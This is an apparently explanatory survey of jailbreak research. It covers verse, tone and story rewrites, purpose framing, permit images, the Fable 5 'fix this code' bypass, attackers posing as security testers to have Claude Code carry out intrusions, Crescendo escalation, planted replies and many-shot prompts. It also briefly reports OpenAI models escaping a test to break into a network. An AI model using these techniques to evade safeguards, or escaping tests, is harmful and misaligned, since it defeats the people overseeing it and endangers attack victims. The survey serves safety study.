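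Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, similarly objects that the design can't separate the effect of verse from that of complicated or unfamiliar language in general, and suggests that experimental prose might work even better. Withholding the poems was a reasonable precaution, but Queiroz points out that it also makes the results hard for others to check.

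*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper, rewords prompts more neutrally by machine-translating them into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. The translation software is not instructed to hide anything, so the result is closer to an ordinary paraphrase. The paper's judge model also separately assesses whether the tested model refused and whether the reply contains usable harmful content, which would deal with the problem of playful replies.

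MLCommons's own jailbreaks for the same benchmark raised the attack success rate from about 20% to 40%. Rewriting the prompts as verse raised it to 43%, from a lower starting rate. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single automatic rewrite can work about as well as techniques that people designed as attacks.

### Which part of the poem matters

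Sorokoletova and colleagues then looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model whose public weights let researchers examine its internal calculations. They gave it almost the same benchmark prompts and poems. The model gave harmful answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems, so the effect was about as large as the average in the earlier study.

A smaller set of 20 hand-labelled pairs gave a very different result. The model answered 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions harmfully. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a large effect. But they cover the same four areas of risk as the 20 handwritten poems from the first study, and if they are the same poems, it matters a good deal that the first study's 62% has no prose rate to compare it with.

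To find out which features of a poem got it past the refusal, the researchers took 30 pairs in which the model had answered the poem and refused the prose. They removed one feature at a time from the poems, or added it to the prose, to see whether the outcome changed. The features included alliteration, unusual vocabulary, word order, rhyme, metre and imagery. On average, changing a single feature altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, or roughly 5 in 30.

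Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into harmful answers, but apparently because of word changes rather than the rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal with synonyms. Similarly, in the earlier bookshop example, where a chatbot must not reveal the endings of novels, a rhyming request might ask whose hand had poured the wine and never mention a murderer.

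The researchers therefore tested vocabulary directly by adding the explicit terms from the prose to the poems and removing them from the prose. This consistently changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral terms did not. It is the most informative result in the study because it separates the effect of vocabulary from that of poetic form. The researchers don't report how many of the 30 pairs changed.

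The researchers conclude that no single poetic feature is responsible, and that poems succeed through a combination of irregular form and softer vocabulary. The evidence for vocabulary is stronger than the evidence for form. In one example, a poem still worked after they removed most of its metrical features, and failed only when almost nothing poetic was left. By then the wording was presumably close to plain prose, so the example fits either explanation.

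On this model, rhyme is neither necessary nor sufficient to get past a refusal, since 25 of the 30 poems still worked without it and 23 of the 30 prose prompts still failed with it. The sample is too small to rank the features. The 5 poems that stopped working without rhyme are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%, and the 7 prose prompts that worked with it are compatible with one from about 12% to 41%.

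Another problem is that the pairs included only poems that had already succeeded and prose prompts that had already failed, so an edit could change the outcome in only one direction. Some borderline prompts would probably have produced a different outcome after any edit of the same size, even an arbitrary one. The researchers report no control using arbitrary edits, so part of the 16% may have nothing to do with poetry.

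### What happens inside the model

The second half of the study is about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes when the model calculates the next one. If verse changes how a model processes a request, the change might appear in the attention weights.

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded these weights while Qwen3-14B wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, then condensed the recordings to 72 numbers per prompt. One number might represent how much weight a group of layers gave to punctuation near the start of the answer. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict something about a prompt or its answer from those numbers.

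The probe for verse was right 98.5% of the time. The probes for whether the answer would be harmful were right only 67% of the time for prose and 66% for verse, compared with about 50% for guessing. More complex classifiers did no better. The researchers infer that the model detects that a prompt is a poem, and that this processing is largely separate from whatever leads it to refuse.

The probe's high score for verse is less impressive than it looks, because counting line breaks is enough to tell most poems from prose. Punctuation was the most useful kind of token for the probe, and the researchers counted line breaks as punctuation. The poems' greater length may also have helped, since a longer prompt spreads attention over more tokens.

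The weak scores for harmful answers are also ambiguous, because the model may have barely registered the harm or may have registered it outside the attention weights. The researchers favour the second explanation and suggest looking at other parts of the network. Condensing everything to 72 averages could also have discarded the relevant detail.

These findings all come from one model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off. They can't explain why Anthropic's models and the GPT-5 family resisted verse much better. Refusal in those models may depend less on particular words, but the Qwen3-14B findings can't establish that.

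### Fear, curiosity and other tones

A change of tone is subtler than a poem because frightened or curious people write to chatbots every day. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) took 512 harmful prompts from three public datasets and rewrote them in 11 styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening. A fearful version of a harmless question might be "I'm so worried I'll ruin my mother's kettle. How do I descale it?" Some rewrites used fixed templates, and GPT-4.1 tailored others to each request. GPT-4.1 also judged the 16 models' answers.

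On HarmBench, one of the three datasets, the reported rate for a small Llama model rose from 7% with the original wording to 64.5% with the tailored rewrites. The average for all 16 models rose from about 10% to 36%, compared with 20% for the templates.

These figures almost certainly overstate the effect of tone. When Panda and Rai break the results down by style, no single style exceeds 14% on HarmBench. The averages of 20% and 36% make sense only if a request counted as a success when any of its 11 versions worked, while the original wording had one attempt. Extra attempts alone can produce a gain like that. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 11 independent attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

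On HarmBench, gentle styles raised the rate slightly, from 10% for the original wording to 13.8% for curious prompts, 13.2% for fearful ones and 12.2% for compassionate ones. Hostile prompts, which were threatening, scolding or passive-aggressive, all scored below 3%.

Even this comparison is uncertain. On JailbreakHub, another of the datasets, the original prompts averaged about 32% and no style exceeded 13%, so the figures for original and restyled prompts may not use the same scale. This wouldn't affect the ranking of the styles, which was similar on all three datasets, with fearful and curious prompts at the top.

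Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled prompts in a neutral tone, which brought the average on HarmBench back down to 11%. They take this as evidence that tone caused the increase. But on JailbreakHub, the neutral rewrites averaged about 6%, compared with 32% for the original prompts, so the rewriting must have removed more than tone.

In this study, larger models resisted changes of style better, at least within the Qwen2.5 family. With tailored rewrites of HarmBench requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 74% of requests and the largest to 7%. The GPT-5 models showed the opposite pattern with poems, so this result is another reason to doubt that small models are generally safer against changes of style.

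### Harmful requests inside folk tales

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same lab as the poems, tested harmful requests placed in 40 short science-fiction stories. Each prompt asked the model to analyse the story using the scheme of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided folk tales into recurring steps, such as the hero receiving guidance. The harmful material was part of the plot, so a thorough analysis would bring it out.

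The stories had an average attack success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any company, at 47.5%, and Qwen's and Meta's had the highest, at 91.2%. Some models that had resisted the handwritten poems did much worse on the stories. The success rate rose from 10% to 43% on GPT-5 and from zero to 38% on GPT-5 nano. The stories carried different requests from the poems, so these comparisons aren't exact, but a model's resistance to verse is a poor guide to its resistance to stories.

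The exact figure of 71.3% is less trustworthy. The researchers label it in one place as the result for all 40 tales and in others as the result for the ten that worked best. If it covers only those ten, it is weak evidence of how well a typical tale works. Some rates for individual models are also puzzling. Qwen3-Max scored 94%, but 94% of 40 tales is 37.6, so the figure can't come from one attempt at each tale.

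The study also can't show how much style contributed. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that the tales would succeed more often than direct requests or ordinary fiction, but they report no rates for either. The prompts combine an unusual style, a fictional setting and a scholarly task, any of which could explain why they worked. Because each story already contained some of the harmful material, a model's answer could count as unsafe while telling the attacker little new.

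*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), a later benchmark from the same line of work, has the same difficulty. It recasts the AILuminate prompts in five literary and scholarly forms, but each prompt also gives the model a task such as interpretation or commentary. It therefore tests a change of style together with an apparently legitimate reason for answering.

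## What happens when a request comes with an innocent purpose?

A stated purpose gives a model a reason to comply, unlike a change of style. People who ask for something sensitive often explain why they need it, and most of them are telling the truth. The explanation is part of the request's framing, which is the purpose, role or setting that the prompt gives for it. But a dishonest user can type exactly the same explanation as an honest one.

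The bookshop chatbot from the first section must not give away the endings of novels, but users could frame a request for an ending in many ways. A user might say they have an essay about the novel due on Monday (study), are writing a sequel (fiction), are researching how crime stories end (research) or are reviewing the book for a newspaper (profession). A user could also use a repair framing, pasting in a summary of the last chapter that names the wrong murderer and asking the chatbot to correct any mistakes. This user makes no claim about themselves and doesn't ask for the ending, but the corrected summary would name the real murderer.

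A request's purpose affects what a useful answer contains, so models have good reason to consider it. A novelist who asks about burglary needs a convincing scene, and a model can write one without giving instructions that would open a real lock. Tailoring the answer to the purpose fails when honest and dishonest users need the same thing. The corrected summary, for example, is as useful to someone who hasn't read the book as to someone who has.

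### When should a stated purpose reassure?

Suppose a million people send a chatbot the same kind of sensitive request, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Suppose also that 90% of the malicious users state an innocent purpose because they expect a refusal otherwise, while only 30% of the honest users state one. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| | Malicious users | Honest users | Share who are malicious |
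|---|---|---|---|
| State a purpose | 900 | 299,700 | 1 in 334 |
| State no purpose | 100 | 699,300 | 1 in 6,994 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

P(malicious | purpose) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003

A user who states a purpose is therefore about three times as likely to be malicious as the average user. Since 99.7% of such users are still honest, the chatbot shouldn't assume that a user who explains a request is malicious, but it shouldn't treat the explanation as a reason for less suspicion either.

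The result depends on how often each group makes the claim. If only 10% of malicious users stated a purpose, they would fall to about 1 in 3,000 of the users who did, and the claim would be mildly reassuring. The first section said that mentioning next week's exam is weak evidence that someone asking about poisons is a student. That is true only while students mention exams more often than poisoners do, and poisoners can start mentioning them as soon as they learn that it works.

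Evidence of an innocent purpose is more reliable when it is hard to fake. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's users is malicious, and the chatbot's owner checks users' professional credentials. If 20% of the honest users pass but only 1% of the malicious ones do, about 1 in 20,000 of those who pass is malicious.

### How much harm is at stake?

Whether to answer depends on the severity of the possible harm as well as the probability. A 1 in 334 chance is negligible if the worst outcome is a spoiled novel, but far too high if it is a mass poisoning.

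Suppose answering an honest user does one unit of good, and answering a malicious user does H units of harm. For users who state a purpose, answering does more good than harm if 900 × H is less than 299,700, or H is below 333. For users who state no purpose, the limit is 6,993.

The model should answer everyone if H is below 333 and refuse everyone if H is above 6,993. The stated purpose affects the decision only between those values, where the model would, perversely, answer people who gave no reason and refuse people who gave one. Attackers would soon stop giving reasons. For most requests, then, the possible harm in the answer is a better guide than the user's explanation.

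H should include only the harm that the answer adds. If a malicious user can get the same information from a textbook or a weaker model, refusing prevents very little harm.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model because the underlying model was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did so even though it expected the extra refusals to frustrate users.

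Refusals can hinder people whose purpose is genuine and urgent. In August 2026, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration about OpenAI models that had escaped a test and broken into another company's network. According to the letter, the victim had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because refusals made American models too hard to use for the job.

### How much does framing change the answer?

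*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of framing by putting the same 272 harmful requests in each of six framings, including an academic analysis, a fictional story and a structured document for the model to complete. It also varied the accompanying image and whether the instructions came as text or inside a picture, which made 16,320 prompts for each of 16 models. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as successful attacks.

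Requests framed as a story, a structured document or an academic analysis generally had the highest attack success rates. The gap between the most and least successful framings was more than 40 percentage points. A request to complete a document doesn't offer an innocent purpose, so a believable excuse can't be the only thing that makes a framing work.

The table shows how much the framings mattered for nine of the models.

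| Model | Average attack success rate | Gap between most and least successful framing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% | 44.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6% | 70.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.1% | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 90.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 62.6 |

GPT-5's gap is small partly because its average is low. It gave harmful answers about 2% of the time on average across six framings, so its gap could be no more than 13 points even if one framing produced all of them. Its actual gap of 8.8 points means that a single framing produced at least two thirds of its harmful answers. By the same reasoning, one framing produced more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. An average can therefore make a model look equally resistant to every framing when one is much more effective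 than the rest, and an attacker only needs to find that one.

Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation. Framing mattered more than the choice of image on all 16 models, and more than the choice between text and picture on 15. But on 14 models, success varied more between harmful requests than between framings. That comparison is somewhat biased against framing, because the range across 272 requests tends to be wider than the range across six framings.

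A bigger limitation is that all six versions of each request have a framing, so the benchmark can compare framings with each other but not with a plain request. The missing comparison matters because, in the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, four of the seven cues did worse than the plain question. Each framing also used a single template, so a different story or academic setting might rank differently.

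Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the study framing more closely in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*. They rewrote 50 harmful requests as questions that a curious student might ask and sent them to 22 models. On average, 16.5 of the 22 models answered each question. OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant; the attack succeeded on it less than 20% of the time.

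The stated purpose seems to have had very little effect. When Luo and colleagues replaced a claim of academic curiosity with a different innocent setting, the results hardly changed, and some versions with no claim worked about as well. Changing the command to a question probably mattered more. Jordan's rewrites, which asked for an explanation instead of a finished product, worked similarly.

This makes it less clear that all the answers were jailbreaks. Luo and colleagues checked by hand that each rewrite kept the aim of the original, but a question about how something works can call for a much less dangerous answer than a demand for a tutorial. They had GPT-4 rate the answers' practicality from 0 to 2. The average was 1.38 on the 12 models that the questions jailbroke most often, so many answers were fairly practical, but not all were complete instructions.

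The figure of 16.5 also depends on a crude test, which counted an answer as harmful unless it contained one of 37 phrases typical of refusals, usually within the first 150 characters. A separate check with GPT-5 as the judge gave success rates of 80% to 96% on five widely used models. But GPT-5 was instructed to flag anything "target-aligned", which could include a general explanation with no dangerous detail.

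### Can a picture of a permit help?

People often back up a claimed purpose with documents. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such documents by adding images to the harmful requests. Without an image, the attack success rate was 34.8%. A picture of an authorisation document raised it by 13 points to 47.7%, and a picture of an identity credential raised it by 10.5 points. Blank or irrelevant images raised it by at most about 2 points.

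The researchers conclude that signs of authority weaken refusals, but most of the increase seems to come from adding any image related to the task. Pictures of dangerous scenes, which don't make the user look trustworthy, also raised the rate by 8.5 points. The authorisation document added about 4.5 points more, which is a more cautious estimate of the effect of apparent permission.

A picture of a permit is only slightly harder to fake than a typed claim. It should lower the estimated chance of malice only if something outside the conversation confirms it is real, as the credential check does in the invented example.

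### Do models respond to intent or to alarming words?

A model that recognised intent would refuse disguised harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound alarming. Luo and colleagues also wrote harmless counterparts to their 50 original requests by negating or replacing key words. For example, a request about a bomb became one about a bomb-shaped cake. Several of the models, including versions of GPT and Claude, refused the harmless counterparts around 20 percentage points more often than the harmful questions phrased in a student's style.

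The researchers take this as evidence that refusals depend on surface wording. That agrees with the Qwen3-14B experiment in the previous section, where replacing explicit terms in a prompt changed whether the model refused. But the scoring may have exaggerated the gap. The list of refusal phrases included "illegal", so a helpful answer about avoiding something illegal could count as a refusal.

For *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) wrote 400 prompts that present a dangerous project as an ordinary engineering task, along with 100 harmless prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, three small open models complied fully with 94.25% of the harmful prompts and refused the rest outright.

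These numbers may be unreliable. The researchers report identical patterns of compliance for all three models, with 377 prompts answered and 23 refused. Three models from different companies would be very unlikely to match exactly, so the score may reflect the prompts, or a mistake in the analysis, more than what the models wrote. GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. It gave a children's-style story about a robot that helps a gardener 8 out of 20 for safety awareness, apparently because the story lacked safety advice.

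The harmless prompts also make a poor control. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these were mostly simple, while the harmful ones were highly technical. The benchmark doesn't include undisguised versions of the dangerous projects, so it can't show how much the disguise helped.

Even the label "harmful" is debatable for some prompts. One published example asks for help cleaning up an industrial pollutant, and the researchers classify it by what could go wrong if someone carried out the design carelessly or with bad intentions. An environmental engineer could send the same prompt. Helping might be a mistake because of the possible damage, but it wouldn't show that the model had missed a hidden intention, since there may not be one. Luo and colleagues also note that inferring intent from a question is hard even for people.

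### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline because of a disagreement about the purpose of a request. In this case, introduced in the first section, Claude Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix the code. The table lists the main events in US Eastern Time, based on Anthropic's account and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

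| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. |
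| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a directive that bars foreign nationals from using either model. |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

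The government's main concern was who else might use the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported in a story carried by Dawn. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

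Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying officials gave no details at first and the company never refused to fix anything.

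Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had tested this more fully. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

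If those results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. H, as defined in the earlier example, was therefore small, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little of the harm the report had demonstrated.

But they don't fully answer the government's concern. Amazon's researchers used known and deliberately planted flaws, which let them check the model's answers. Weaker models can find such flaws, though, so the results are little evidence of whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to serious flaws that only it could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. Fox Business, by contrast, reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

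The published evidence favours Anthropic's narrower account. The company named the models it compared, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that other models could do similar work (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The government published no demonstration of the wider claim. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said only that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Still, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and outsiders could not check either side's description of Amazon's report because it was not public.

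### Is "fix this code" a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's paper, reports that the request that worked was "fix this code". She wrote this in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the company she founded. Anthropic's statement on 12 June describes a request to read a codebase and fix any flaws. The two accounts agree, but they aren't fully independent, because Anthropic gave Moussouris the paper and asked for her opinion.

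Whether the second request is equivalent to the first depends on what the user does with the result. A security review produces a list of flaws, and a repair produces corrected code. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Kahn points out that this could make the process useful to an attacker. Similarly, comparing the corrected summary of the novel with the original summary shows where the errors were.

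Moussouris denies that this was a bypass and expected that any attempt to block such requests would make the model worse at defence. Amazon's researchers produced scripts to test the patches, but a script that checks whether a patch works may have to trigger the original flaw, so it can also demonstrate an attack. That may be why Moussouris writes about test scripts while Anthropic's later account mentions code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

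By the first section's definition, the request was still a jailbreak, though a minor one. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block searches for vulnerabilities, including many harmless ones, and the request to fix the code got some of the blocked output anyway. Anthropic places it in the safety margin. Moussouris objects to the policy, because she thinks the model should never have withheld this kind of help, but a request can get past a safeguard even if the safeguard was a mistake.

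The choice of word mattered in practice because "jailbreak" suggested a broken safeguard on a dangerous model, while "bug fixing" described routine programming work. In their letter, the senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable weaknesses and from abilities that create an unacceptable risk. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique but flags more harmless coding requests.

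### Spies who posed as security testers

Amazon's researchers had a legitimate purpose and caused no known harm with the flaws they found. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November, the attackers lied about their purpose and carried out break-ins.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state but, as The Record noted, did not explain the attribution.

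The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Security firms break into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they use many of the same tools. An honest tester could have given the same explanation, so the attackers' wording alone would not have revealed that they were lying.

Besides claiming a false purpose, the attackers used software that split each operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and no instance had the context that would have shown what the tasks were for. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" but gives no figures for how often Claude would have complied without it, so the case doesn't show how much the false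 purpose contributed to the attack's success.

Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

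At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic's systems eventually detected this sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations. A pattern of activity is much harder to fake than a job title, because an attacker who wants to look like an ordinary tester has to attack fewer targets or work more slowly. But such a pattern takes time to appear, and by then the group had already broken into several of its targets.

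## How does the earlier conversation change the next answer?

The spies in Anthropic's case kept each instance of Claude from seeing the whole operation. Other attacks depend on the opposite, a model that sees everything in the conversation so far, including its own words. If s is the system prompt, u₁ to uₙ are the user's messages and r₁ onwards are the model's replies, the model draws its next reply from

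P(rₙ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₙ)

A user can therefore change the next answer by first getting the model to write something that leads up to it.

In the bookshop example, the chatbot must not give away the endings of novels. A user asks how many suspects a certain novel has, which any review might mention. The user then asks what motive each suspect has, and then which of them the detective rules out. The chatbot has now listed five suspects and cleared four, and the user asks it to say more about the one who is left. The user has not asked who the murderer is. A filter that read the four messages separately would flag none of them, and "the one who is left" can't be understood without the chatbot's earlier answers.

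### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft named this kind of attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), later published at USENIX Security 2025. The user opens with a general question, then asks the model, message by message, to build on what it has just written. The user's messages can all be harmless.

A small test with swearing on Llama 2 70B examined how this works. It measured how likely the model was to open its reply with "Sure" and how likely with "I", as in "I cannot".

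| Earlier messages | Last message | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write a history of one swear word | 36.2% |
| A history of English swearing | Write a history of one swear word | 99.99% |
| A history of the word | Write a paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | Write a paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Write a paragraph using the word, identified by its usual euphemism | Under 1% |

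The prompts in the last two rows follow the same history and make the same request, yet replacing "it" with the euphemism almost eliminated compliance. The euphemism alone can't explain this, because the model had already written the word's history without refusing. It refused when a single message contained the complete request. This suggests that the earlier conversation let the user leave out the part that would have drawn a refusal, rather than making the model generally more willing to swear. However, the test covers one mild request on an old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows.

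Russinovich and colleagues also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. The model became more likely to comply as they included more of the reply, even after they removed the most influential sentence. The exception was a sentence reminding the reader that the word is controversial.

A larger test of Crescendo used GPT-4 to run the conversations, each up to ten rounds long, on 50 harmful tasks, with ten runs per task. Of these runs, 56.2% succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one run succeeded for 98% of tasks on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. The best of four rival methods averaged 40.0% of runs on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. The abstract gives Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 as 29–61%, which is 16 to 34 percentage points.

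When the target model refused a question, the program deleted that question from the conversation and tried a different one, up to ten times per run. In the manual tests, the researchers did the same with the edit function in ChatGPT and Gemini. The conversation therefore almost never contained the target model's own refusals, which matters a good deal when comparing these figures with others.

Social psychologists call this escalation foot-in-the-door. The commitment cue that Meincke and colleagues tested is a two-message version of it. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) describes an automated attack in which each message asks for something only slightly more harmful than the last. According to Jordan, such attacks reach average success rates of 84% to 94%.

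Models varied widely around those averages. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared foot-in-the-door attacks with and without the conversation history. Even with the history, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in only 0.2% of the attempts to obtain illegal content and in none of the attempts to obtain offensive content. The history raised Claude 3 Haiku's compliance rate by one percentage point, to 1.35%. It affected OpenAI's models the most.

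The models' internal activity may explain this. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that during a Crescendo conversation, a model's internal activity is closer to its activity on harmless requests than it is when the same request arrives in one message. A defence built on single-message examples also failed to stop the attack.

### Planting an earlier reply

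In Crescendo the target model writes the earlier replies itself, whereas Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Response Attack*, fabricated the earlier exchange. They had a second model tone down a harmful question and write a mildly harmful reply to it, then presented both to the target model as earlier turns in the conversation, followed by a message asking for more. They compare this with priming in psychology, where exposure to one thing influences the response to the next.

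With up to three invented dialogues per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 94.8% of requests across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the planted reply was only an outline, the average was 89.1%. The researchers then limited the attack to one dialogue per request and varied what the context contained.

| What the context held | Average success rate |
|---|---|
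| Toned-down question, full planted reply, follow-up | 78.8% |
| Toned-down question, planted outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| The full version, run together as a single message | About 75% |
| Toned-down question alone | 48.5% |
| Full version, but with only an agreeing sentence as the planted reply | 40.5% |

The planted reply seems to add about 30 points, though this is probably a slight overestimate because the comparison also removes the follow-up message, which asks for something more specific. A planted sentence of agreement did worse than no planted reply, so the content of the reply must matter more than whether it expresses agreement.

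The conversational format hardly matters either, since the single-message version did nearly as well. *M2S* (2025) had already converted multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, mainly to save time. The effect apparently comes from the text before the request, whether or not that text is a real exchange.

Mild text worked better than blunt text. In one pair of tests, Miao and colleagues left out the opening question and changed only how the second model produced the planted reply. Replies to a toned-down question led to success 75.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for replies to the original harmful question. The gap was wider on GPT-4.1, at 82.0% against 50.5%.

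The harm these answers add is harder to judge, because an attacker who plants a full harmful reply must already have one. Miao and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's answers shared few phrases with the planted replies, but a close paraphrase would also share few phrases. The outline version is more worrying because the model fills in details that the attacker lacked. None of the eight models is current or from Anthropic.

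*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a starker result for a newer model. In tests at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer.

### Long runs of examples

Language models pick up patterns from their context. After a few English sentences paired with French translations, a model will usually translate the next sentence too. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, uses the same ability. The prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges, often more than a hundred, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The real request comes at the end.

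Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law, a result that *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced on a small Llama model. In its simplest form,

L(n) = C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples and L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, so a lower L means a likelier answer. Suppose that α is 0.5 and L is 4 with 16 examples, which are invented values. The probability of the harmful answer is then about 2%. Quadrupling the examples to 64 halves L and raises the probability to 14%, and quadrupling them again to 256 raises it to 37%. Longer context windows therefore looked like a growing risk.

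The technique has since become much less effective, at least in the published comparisons. Russinovich and colleagues used 100 examples in 2024 and succeeded in 37.0% of attempts on GPT-4 and 35.4% on Gemini Pro. Miao and colleagues averaged 6.7% across their eight newer models, with no successes on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two teams built the attack differently, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. A context of a hundred openly harmful exchanges is also very blunt, and Miao and colleagues' results suggest that blunt text is less effective than subtler text.

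### Do extra messages help against current models?

Older work suggested that spreading an attack over several messages makes it far more effective. *M2S* cites a study in which people who did this succeeded more than 70% of the time against strong defences, while automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates. The attacks differed in whether a person or a program ran them as well as in length, so the extra messages may not explain the whole gap.

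*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) supports the older view for some open models. Four of them gave no harmful answers under its single-message attack. When the attack split each request into parts and sent them over several messages, success ranged from 5.0% on OLMo to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor designed for such sequences running. A model's resistance to single messages evidently did not reliably predict its resistance to several. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports that, for the same harmful aims, success rises with the number of turns. However, it groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which favors the long ones when they are compared with newly generated single messages.

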